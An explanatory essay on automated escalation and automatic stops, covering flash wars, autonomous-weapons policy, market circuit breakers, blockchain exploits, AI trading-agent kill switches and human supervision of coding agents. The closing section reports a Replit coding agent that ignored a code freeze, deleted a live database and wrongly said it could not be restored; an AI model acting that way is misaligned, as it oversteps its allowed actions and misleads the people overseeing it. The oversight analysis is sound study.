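Scharre's best-known worry is a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010. Suppose two hostile countries send armed drones into the same disputed waters, each side's programmed to return fire. One drone mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and shoots. The other side's drones fire back, the first side's do the same, and both sides lose people and ships before any leader has learned of the first shot. Neither government chose to fight, but each has records showing that the other attacked. Scharre points out that nobody can pause a war the way an exchange can pause trading, as CME did for five seconds in 2010.

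A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. If each shot provokes g shots from the other side on average, the nth answer contains

gⁿ

shots. With g at 1.2 and an answer every five seconds, the thirtieth answer comes after two and a half minutes and contains about 237 shots. With g at 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five shots in all, however fast the machines are. Speed determines whether leaders can step in, but the rules for returning fire determine whether they need to.

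Escalation can begin before either side fires. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) gives the example of a system that estimates a 70 per cent chance of an attack and moves its own forces into a defensive posture. The other side's system classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first system's prediction. White adds that an adversary could start this escalation deliberately by feeding false data to a sensor.

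White also draws the analogy with the flash crash, but he blames competing high-frequency programs and leaves out the large sale that started it. The analogy is also weak because trading programs can respond to one another in microseconds, while a missile has to fly to its target. If each side waits for a ten-minute flight to end before it responds, thirty responses take five hours. The danger is greatest where weapons are already close together, as drones and ships often are in a crisis, or where a system responds to a launch without waiting for the impact.

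### A wargame with thinking machines

No flash war has happened, so the closest thing to a test is a wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes one about a future conflict in East Asia in which the armed forces had AI and autonomous weapons. Players chose how much autonomy to give their machines.

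The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also gave their machines more autonomy to signal determination. This makes the problem worse, because a government that wants to look resolute in a crisis has a reason to remove people from the decision just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, a commander might recognise that an enemy ship had turned away to avoid a fight, while software might record only that the ship had moved. Crewed weapons seemed to deter attacks better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects a stronger response for killing people than for destroying a machine.

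RAND calls the study exploratory. The game shows that intelligent people can lose control of the outcome even when they choose the settings, but one game can't show how likely such escalation is. The designers also had to invent how future weapons would behave, so different assumptions might have produced a calmer result. The researchers recommended games with other scenarios.

### Reasons to stay slow

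One objection is that governments don't want to start wars by accident. Unlike a trading firm, which gains from being first thousands of times a day, a country gains little by returning fire two seconds sooner if the result is a war it didn't want. Countries with missile submarines have even less reason to hurry a nuclear decision. An enemy can't expect to destroy all the submarines in a first strike, so leaders can wait to find out what happened.

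David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers during the Cold War considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. The leadership instead chose a system called Perimeter, which left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. Perimeter could reduce the pressure to launch early, since leaders who were sure of retaliation didn't have to act on an uncertain warning.

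Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, also counts against the simplest form of the flash-war argument. It found that individual technologies usually contribute to failures of deterrence but are seldom the main cause. Countries fight over territory or because they misjudge each other, and fast weapons make these conflicts harder to control. But the study found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen the traditional causes of war, and it forecast that this combination would become more likely over the next two decades.

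The objection is convincing for nuclear weapons but much weaker for a ship's gun. A captain can't slow down a decision that has to be made in five seconds, and a government that places automatic defences near an opponent's has accepted some risk of an exchange of fire. A short, deadly clash that leaders then have hours to contain is therefore more plausible than a full war within seconds. Containing it could still be hard, with sailors dead and each side convinced that the other fired first.

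White proposes that commanders set the limits before a crisis begins. They would require near-certainty before a system fires in a tense but peaceful situation, and less during an attack. When certainty was low, the system would default to a defensive or passive response. In the formula above, such defaults lower g. The weak point is the certainty score. White acknowledges that a model trained on past events may not recognise a new kind of trick, so it could give a wrong answer with high certainty, as Patriot's software did.

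### The American rules

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, this does not require a human in the loop. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

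The directive separates weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. It is "operator-supervised" if an operator watches it and can intervene, which is roughly what having a person "on the loop" means.

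New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they don't select people as targets. The exemption makes sense when there are only seconds to respond, but it means that the weapons with the least time for human judgement are also exempt from one of the main reviews. They still have to pass tests. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes requirements that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt, and that trained operators can readily understand the controls.

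These rules are now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December. It must tell Congress about any change within 30 days but doesn't have to tell the public. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes separate drafts in the Senate and the House, and it was uncertain whether either would become law.

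In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets, which it did not release to the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, quotes the doctrine as anticipating a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare might require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine the future, but together they suggest that the present arrangement may not last.

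The Pentagon has few staff to oversee military AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

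### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. It probably required little change from either side, since neither had announced plans to automate that decision, but each could now hold the other to a public promise.

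The United States has since cancelled a written safeguard that barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The safeguard was in guidance associated with the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and NSPM-11 replaced both documents. The new memorandum's classified annex may contain a replacement. Congress also declared in its defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, and a presidential memorandum can't repeal that.

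The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that warns leaders of an attack. It also leaves out conventional weapons, so two countries' ships could automatically open fire on each other without either government breaking its promise.

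## Limits and stops that work without a person

A stock exchange can pause trading, but no comparable body can pause two warships that open fire on each other automatically. Since the crash of October 1987, exchanges and regulators have tried many kinds of automatic stop, meaning a limit, pause or shutdown that takes effect without a human decision at that moment. People still decide what should trigger the stop, but they do so beforehand, when they have time to think. Software companies and the programmers of blockchain funds have built their own stops, with mixed results.

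### Checks before an order leaves

The easiest time to stop a bad order is before it leaves the firm, and the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires American brokers to check orders then. When the SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The broker's computer now has to reject any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or seems to duplicate an earlier one. The broker must control the limits itself, so customers can't lift them.

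The SEC let each broker choose suitable limits, and a firm can easily limit the wrong quantity. Knight Capital's 4 million unwanted trades in 2012 averaged only about 100 shares each. A cap on the size of a single order would have let nearly all of them through, whereas a cap on the running total or the rate would have stopped them.

A common way to cap the rate is to give a program an allowance of b orders, which refills at r orders a second. Each order uses up one unit, and the software rejects orders while the allowance is empty. In T seconds the program can send at most

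b + rT

orders. The trading firm in the earlier example could bear a loss of $500,000, risked up to $500 on each bad order and needed five minutes to stop its program. If r is 3 and b is 100, the program can send 1,000 orders in five minutes, which would use up exactly $500,000. The allowance lets the program respond to sudden news with a burst of orders, and the refill rate prevents a fault from continuing at that pace.

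Each check takes time, which matters to firms that compete over microseconds. A broker that checked voluntarily would lose customers to one that didn't, so requiring every broker to check works better than leaving the choice to each of them.

A limit also gives little protection if the person it is meant to stop can easily override it. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field, which created an order worth $444 billion. The British regulators who fined the bank in 2024 found that its controls had blocked $255 billion of the order. For the rest, the software showed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to spread sales over the day, which sold $1.4 billion, less than 1 per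 cent, before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. The program's slow pace probably did more to contain the mistake than the warnings did.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a program that is already trading by blocking new orders and canceling the ones still waiting. A person can press it, or the firm can connect it to a trigger such as a loss limit. Many exchanges also offer to cancel a firm's waiting orders automatically if its connection drops, because a firm that has lost contact can't withdraw outdated prices. Since January 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at every exchange at once. The firm's risk staff normally decide when trading can resume.

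A switch that waits for a person is subject to the whole human decision loop, which at Knight took 45 minutes.

Kill switches can also leave a job half-finished, because they stop new trades but leave completed ones in force. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares in an index fund and sells $10 million of futures on the same index, so that a general fall in prices would cost the firm nothing. If the switch takes effect after the purchase but before the sale, the firm owns $10 million of shares with no protection against a fall. A 2 per cent drop while the staff work out what has happened would cost it $200,000.

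One remedy is a "reduce only" mode, which lets the program close positions but not open or enlarge them. This works if the firm has accurate records of what it owns. Knight's monitoring figures were late and wrong when trading was heavy, so a reduce-only switch that relied on them might have blocked sales the firm needed to make. The switch should therefore use records from a source other than the program it controls, such as the exchange's confirmations.

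### Price bands on single shares

After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares, and from 2013 replaced them with a system called limit up-limit down. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies and 10 per cent for most smaller ones, and it is wider for very cheap shares and near the close of trading.

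If a large company's shares have averaged $50.00, nobody can trade them below $47.50 or above $52.50. When the lowest offer drops to $47.50, trading stops everywhere for five minutes unless buyers take the shares offered at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds. Nobody has to approve the pause. The exchange that listed the company then collects orders and reopens trading with an auction, but it can extend the pause if the orders don't produce a reasonable price.

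Because the band follows the average, it stops fast moves rather than large ones. If a share fell steadily by 1 per cent a minute, the average would trail the price by only 2 or 3 per cent, so the price would never reach the band. The share would lose 45 per cent of its value in an hour without a pause in trading. This is deliberate, since an hour is long enough for people to notice a fall and decide whether to buy.

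The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had plunged overnight, and American prices dropped steeply at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each, mostly in the first hour or so. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Firms that trade such a fund normally keep its price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund becomes cheaper than those shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. That morning, many shares had opened late or were already halted, so the firms could not value every fund's shares or sell them all. If 30 per cent of a fund's holdings have no current price, and a firm thinks those shares might be worth 10 per cent less than before, it has to allow for a 3 per cent error in the fund's value, and more if it can't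 protect itself by selling the shares. Many firms offered very low prices or none. A Vanguard fund of consumer-goods companies briefly fell 32 per cent while the shares it held fell about 9 per cent.

Some funds then hit the upper limit as they recovered, because their averages came from the first, badly priced trades of the day. A return to sensible prices therefore counted as a sudden spike and triggered a halt. Exchanges have since changed how they set the band at the opening and reopen shares after a pause. But the halts had the same basic problem as the firms' private pauses in 2010, since each halt stopped one part of a connected market while the rest kept moving.

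### Halting the whole market

A market-wide halt avoids this problem by stopping trading in all shares at once. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day at any hour. The first two halts end automatically, and each can happen only once a day.

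The exchanges have used these thresholds since 2013, and the market first reached one in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and much of the economy shut down. The 7 per cent halt took effect on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and on the 16th it began one second after the opening. The index still fell sharply on all four days, closing 9.5 per cent down on the 12th and 12 per cent down on the 16th, but it never reached the second threshold.

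A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that they had worked as intended. It found that markets reopened in an orderly way, with no significant rush to sell as the fall neared 7 per cent. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and they couldn't observe how March 2020 would have gone without halts. Any calm after a halt is also hard to interpret, because halts are triggered at extreme moments, which tend to give way to milder ones anyway. The slide ended only on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced large new support for lending. A halt can give investors 15 minutes to think, but if they still want to sell afterwards, prices will keep falling.

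### China's four days

China tried a similar rule with tighter thresholds. From 1 January 2016, a move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5 per cent by shortly after one in the afternoon. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the fall reached 7 per cent in about six minutes. On Thursday the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7 per cent within a minute or two of the pause ending. The market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. That evening the regulators suspended the rule, and their spokesman blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring it about.

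Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares rose on the first day without the rule but fell by far more than that over the following weeks, so the rule did not cause the whole slide. But it is hard to explain without the rule why the last two percentage points of the drop came so quickly on both days.

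### How a halt can attract the price

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain the magnet effect with a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about a company's prospects, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls by a set percentage.

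Borrowing is dangerous for someone who can't trade. An optimist with $100 of his own money and $200 of debt owns $300 of shares, and a fall of one-third would wipe him out. While the market is open, he can limit this risk by selling a few shares at a time as the price drops. Once it closes he can't sell, so he wants to repay the debt before then. As the price nears the threshold that closes the market, all the optimists sell for the same reason. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price.

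The prospect of a halt therefore lowers prices before the halt happens. It also makes them more volatile, and the extra volatility makes the halt more likely. Suppose a price wanders at random, with a typical move of σ per cent in a minute, and stands x per cent above the threshold. The chance that it touches the threshold within t minutes is about

2Φ(−x / (σ√t))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls more than −z standard deviations below its average. With x at 1, σ at 0.1 and an hour to go, the chance is about 20 per cent. If fear of the halt raises σ to 0.15, the chance nearly doubles, to 39 per cent. (The formula is a standard one and much simpler than the model in the paper.)

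The effect on volatility in the model is stronger when the pessimists own little, because a small group of pessimists hardly affects the price in normal trading, but its opinion sets the price near the threshold.

The basic model fits China's second threshold, which closed the market until the next day, better than it fits a 15-minute pause, which gives a borrower less to fear. The distance between thresholds matters too. After the first pause, a trader in China was only two percentage points from being locked in overnight, while a trader in the US would have been six points from another 15-minute pause and 13 points from a halt for the rest of the day. This may be why the working group found no magnet effect in March 2020.

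The effect is hard to demonstrate in real prices because a price falling quickly near a threshold will often reach it anyway. A researcher has to estimate how the price would have moved without the threshold. The model also leaves out the main reasons for having halts, which are faulty programs, false reports and people who need time to find out what is going on, so it isn't an argument against every halt.

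### Staged release and automatic rollback

Software companies limit the damage from a faulty update with staged releases, which start on a few machines. With automatic rollback, the release system halts the update and restores the previous version by itself if crashes or errors in the first group rise above a set level. An engineer then decides whether to try again.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share f of machines at random, the chance that at least one of n machines shows it is

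1 − (1 − f)^n

A fault that strikes every machine, like the one in the CrowdStrike update, appears in the first group almost at once. But a fault that strikes one machine in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a group of 100. The company would need a group of about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and even then, one crash among 3,000 machines could be mistaken for an ordinary breakdown.

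The company also has to wait long enough between stages for faults to appear. Suppose it widens a release every ten minutes, from 1 per cent of machines to 10, then 50, then all of them. The release is complete after half an hour, so if a fault takes an hour to appear, the stages give no protection, just as Knight's gradual installation gave none.

Rollback works only if the old version is safe and the machine can still receive it. The old version wasn't safe at Knight, and many machines couldn't receive it in the CrowdStrike outage. An update may also have done something that restoring the software doesn't undo, such as deleting records or sending payments. An engineer who plans to rely on rollback should make any irreversible change in a separate, later step.

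### A waiting period that helped: The DAO

Sometimes the best protection for an irreversible step is a mandatory delay before it. The stock exchange IEX delays orders by microseconds so that its own computer can update prices first. People need a much longer delay to respond, and two thefts from blockchain programs show how much it matters where the delay is placed.

A blockchain is a shared ledger copied across many independent computers. Ethereum is a blockchain where people can also store programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Normally nobody can reverse a payment. The DAO was an investment fund run by such a program. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from thousands of people who were to vote on how to invest the money.

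A member who disagreed with the others could split off and take his share into a new fund. The program did this in the wrong order, sending the ether before it reduced the member's balance. On 17 June an attacker joined with a program of his own, which responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. Because the balance still showed the full amount, The DAO kept paying. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $60 million, into a new fund that he controlled.

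The attacker couldn't spend the stolen ether yet, because nobody could take ether out of a new fund for its first 27 days, and the rules then required a further period for debate. The designers had meant this time for gathering members and discussing investments, but it also gave people time to respond to the theft. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety before other attackers could take it. Ethereum's developers first planned to make the network refuse transactions from the attacker's fund, but dropped the idea when researchers found that attackers could use the change to overload the network. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved the stolen ether to a program from which members could claim refunds.

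The waiting period was useless by itself, because the DAO members' own proposals to repair its program had to wait as well. The delay helped because people outside the fund had the power to override the program and needed time to agree to do so. Some people objected that a ledger a majority can rewrite isn't worth much, and they kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

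### A shortcut that didn't: Beanstalk

Beanstalk was a program on Ethereum that issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money in it received votes on changes to its code. An ordinary proposal stayed open for about a week. For emergencies, the designers let the holders of two-thirds of the votes put a proposal into effect once it was a day old.

On Saturday 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk, one to give him its funds and one to donate to Ukraine. On Easter Sunday, he took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no security because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, unless the borrower repays within it. In that same transaction, he deposited the money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, approved his own proposal through the emergency route, collected the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk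 lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

Beanstalk did have a one-day delay in which anyone could have read the proposal, but apparently nobody recognised it as an attack, and its author had almost no votes at the time. There was no delay between acquiring votes and using them. Even a few seconds' wait there, long enough for the next group of transactions, would have defeated the attack, because the attacker had to return the borrowed money before the first transaction ended.

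Removing every shortcut can also prolong a failure. In September 2021 a faulty update to Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, began to give some users far too much of its own currency. About $80 million worth was at risk at first. The programmers saw the mistake within hours, but any correction had to go through a vote and a waiting period that together took about a week. During that week someone released tens of millions of dollars more.

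The three cases suggest letting a small group freeze a program immediately, while still requiring a wait for anything that moves money or changes the code. A thief who seized the emergency power could then cause an outage but not take the funds. This arrangement would have suited both Beanstalk and Compound, though users have to trust the group not to freeze the program for its own reasons.

### Where to set the threshold

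A threshold must be tight enough to catch faults but loose enough to allow legitimate activity. The usual approach is to set it just above the highest level recorded in normal use. Suppose a firm's programs send at most 200 orders a second on ordinary days and 800 on days of major news. A limit of 500 would catch many faults, but it would also shut the firm down on major news days. The problem is worse if other firms have calculated their limits the same way, because the limits will all take effect on the same afternoon, as many did on 6 May 2010.

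The firm could set the limit relative to recent activity, for example at twice the average of the last ten minutes. This allows for busy days but can miss a gradual fault. If a faulty program speeds up by 5 per cent a minute, its rate grows more than eighteenfold in an hour yet stays well below twice its own recent average. The fund company's selling program in 2010 had a rule of this type, and the price bands have the same weakness. A sensible compromise is a relative limit for daily use with a fixed ceiling above it that nobody can raise on the day.

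Thresholds also tend to rise, because everyone notices a false stop and someone has to explain the lost business, while nobody can point to a disaster that a tight limit prevented. China's regulators went further and abolished their rule after its fourth day of use. They were probably right to, but a firm that loosens a limit after each complaint will end up with no effective limit.

### Stopping things on purpose

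Attackers can set off these stops on purpose, just as they can provoke automatic containment. How much this matters depends mostly on how hard the stops are to trigger. To push a large company's shares down 5 per cent, a manipulator has to sell to every buyer at the prices in between, which is expensive and illegal. Locking a thousand employees out of their accounts with wrong passwords costs almost nothing. Stops that are easy to trigger should therefore be short and end by themselves, so that an attacker has to keep attacking to maintain them. A stop that lasts until a person lifts it is safer against a real fault but gives a saboteur more power.

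An attacker may be able to trigger an automatic rollback by making a new release look unhealthy, perhaps by sending it requests that cause errors. The release system could then restore an older version with a flaw the attacker knows how to exploit. The company can prevent this by blocking rollbacks to versions that predate its last security fix, but then the system cannot roll back that fix if it is faulty.

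### When the stop has the same fault

A stop can fail for the same reason as the system it guards. This happened to the program that checked CrowdStrike's update and to Cloudflare's control panel.

Reliability engineers estimate the effect with a quantity called β, the share of a safeguard's failures that have a cause in common with the others. If each of two checks misses a fault with probability p, both miss it with probability of about

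βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two checks each miss one fault in 100. If they are fully independent (β = 0), both miss one fault in 10,000. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause (β = 0.1), both miss about one in 930, so faults get through nearly eleven times as often. A third check of the same design would hardly help, because the common cause would make it miss the same faults.

A separate limit at the exchange does more good. A broker counts the orders its software records as sent, while an exchange can count the orders it receives. If the exchange has its own limit, orders sent by a broker's faulty software must also pass a check that another company programmed.

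### A switch for AI trading agents

The Bank of England is considering whether markets will need a new stop for AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a kind of kill switch that would restrict or halt trading across the whole market if "faulty AI models" caused a crash. She presented this as a question for research rather than a plan.

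In April, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was testing whether agents would sell together in a crisis, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. The Bank is working on a project called Logos with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The project simulates a market of agents to find out which features of their design produce herding. Breeden said such work could also test alternatives to a switch, such as designing agents' goals to take account of the public interest.

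Breeden did not say what would trigger the switch, who would operate it or how trading would resume. A fall in prices is easy to measure and can trigger the existing British and American pauses. But a switch for "faulty AI models" would have to distinguish quickly between a fault and a well-founded panic. If it stopped only the agents, exchanges would also need to know which orders came from them. European rules that Britain has kept require firms to label orders from trading algorithms, but the label identifies the firm's algorithm, not the AI model behind it, so two firms' agents could rely on the same model without the labels showing it.

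Stopping only the agents might also make a crash worse. Suppose a falling market has 100 sell orders and 80 buy orders. If agents placed 70 of the sell orders and 30 of the buy orders, removing them leaves 30 sell orders and 50 buy orders, and the price should recover. If they placed 30 of the sell orders and 70 of the buy orders, removing them leaves 70 sell orders and 10 buy orders. The Bank has reason to worry about the second case. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous agents could threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, collude, and amplify price swings.

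Agents could produce a magnet effect too. A language model can read the rules of a halt as easily as a person can, and one instructed to protect its owner's money may sell before the halt begins.

The Bank of England runs a consortium of people from banks, technology companies and universities, who speak for themselves and not for the Bank. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that AI agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some members also worried about what else a kill switch could stop, such as payments across the financial system when it shuts down a single system. Others asked whether AI agents posed any new problem compared with ordinary trading algorithms. Part of the answer was that an agent may not do the same thing twice, which would make it hard to predict from tests when it will trip a threshold.

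By June the consortium had moved towards smaller stops inside each firm. One group proposed that firms decide in advance which signals reveal each kind of failure, how little evidence is enough to diagnose it and which prepared control will contain it. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month, another group pointed out that trouble could spread within minutes of an AI provider's outage, while errors shared by many firms might build up slowly and become visible only when someone compared the firms. No single firm's stop would respond to these shared errors. The consortium planned to publish its conclusions later in the year.

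Regulated British firms, at least, still have time to design automatic limits and stops. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 of them, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80 per cent already used AI agents but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Even with planned uses included, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to carry out high-impact actions such as executing trades or starting payments. These are shares of firms, not of trading, and the ten largest respondents ran 43 per cent of all the AI systems in the survey, so a change of policy at a few of them could matter more than these percentages suggest.

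The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, would start with tests rather than formal regulation. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as wanting to ensure that intervention in advanced AI models is "both possible and effective". He was writing about AI in general, but a trading switch would need the same test, preferably on a day when the market is closed.

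## What people can still decide

Even with an automatic stop, people still make decisions such as where to set its threshold and when to restart the system. They can supervise a fast machine in four roles: approving each action, vetoing an action during a fixed waiting period, setting limits in advance, and reviewing what happened afterwards. Which roles are suitable depends on how quickly harm can occur, and each role requires different knowledge.

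### Four roles

Someone who approves each action can prevent even instant harm, because nothing happens until she agrees, but there may be too many actions for her to review. If she needs 20 seconds for each, she can judge 180 an hour, while Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second. She also has to know what each action will do and whether anyone can undo it.

With a veto, the action waits for a set time and then goes ahead unless someone objects. This works if the wait is longer than the human decision loop, but waiting actions pile up. The average number waiting is

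λW

where λ is the number of new actions a minute and W is the wait in minutes. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute, with a ten-minute wait for each, would have 200 waiting. Many would depend on earlier ones, so the agent would soon stall. A veto therefore suits rare, serious actions, such as deleting a database. The person has to see the notice and recognise the danger in it, as apparently nobody did at Beanstalk, because silence counts as consent.

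A limit set in advance can handle harm at any speed because software enforces it. The person who sets it doesn't need to know about individual actions, but must foresee the kind of harm and know what normal activity looks like.

Reviewing decisions afterwards is enough when harm is small, slow or reversible, and it can stop a fault from recurring. If a fault would cost $50,000 every month, a review that leads to a repair after the first loss saves $550,000 over the year. The reviewer needs complete records and has to find the real cause.

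### Watching a reliable machine

Approval and veto depend on people noticing when the machine is wrong. People often miss its errors because they tend to accept an automated system's output and stop checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that usually reported when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. An earlier study by the same group found similar errors among airline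 pilots, so experience doesn't remove the problem.

People can become less watchful when automation's reliability stays constant. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers detected about 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. They did well in both conditions when watching the gauges was their only job, but most people who supervise software have other work to do as well.

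Someone who notices a problem may still need time to regain control. In a 2014 driving simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in a 2017 simulator study that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at 70 miles an hour. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer.

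The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study faced no emergency, so some may have taken their time. But their response times varied so widely that it is risky for designers to plan around one assumed time, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

The same problem occurs with coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask permission before each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes.

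Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so the 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

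Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a program that blocks any that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Real users might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default for many customers. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and the company recommends it for important changes to live systems.

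One remedy is to ask people fewer questions. A programmer who spends three seconds on each of 200 requests could use the same ten minutes to read five plans for two minutes each. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do read them, though many rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, so they no longer approve each command. A safer alternative is a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability.

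### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by the American company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

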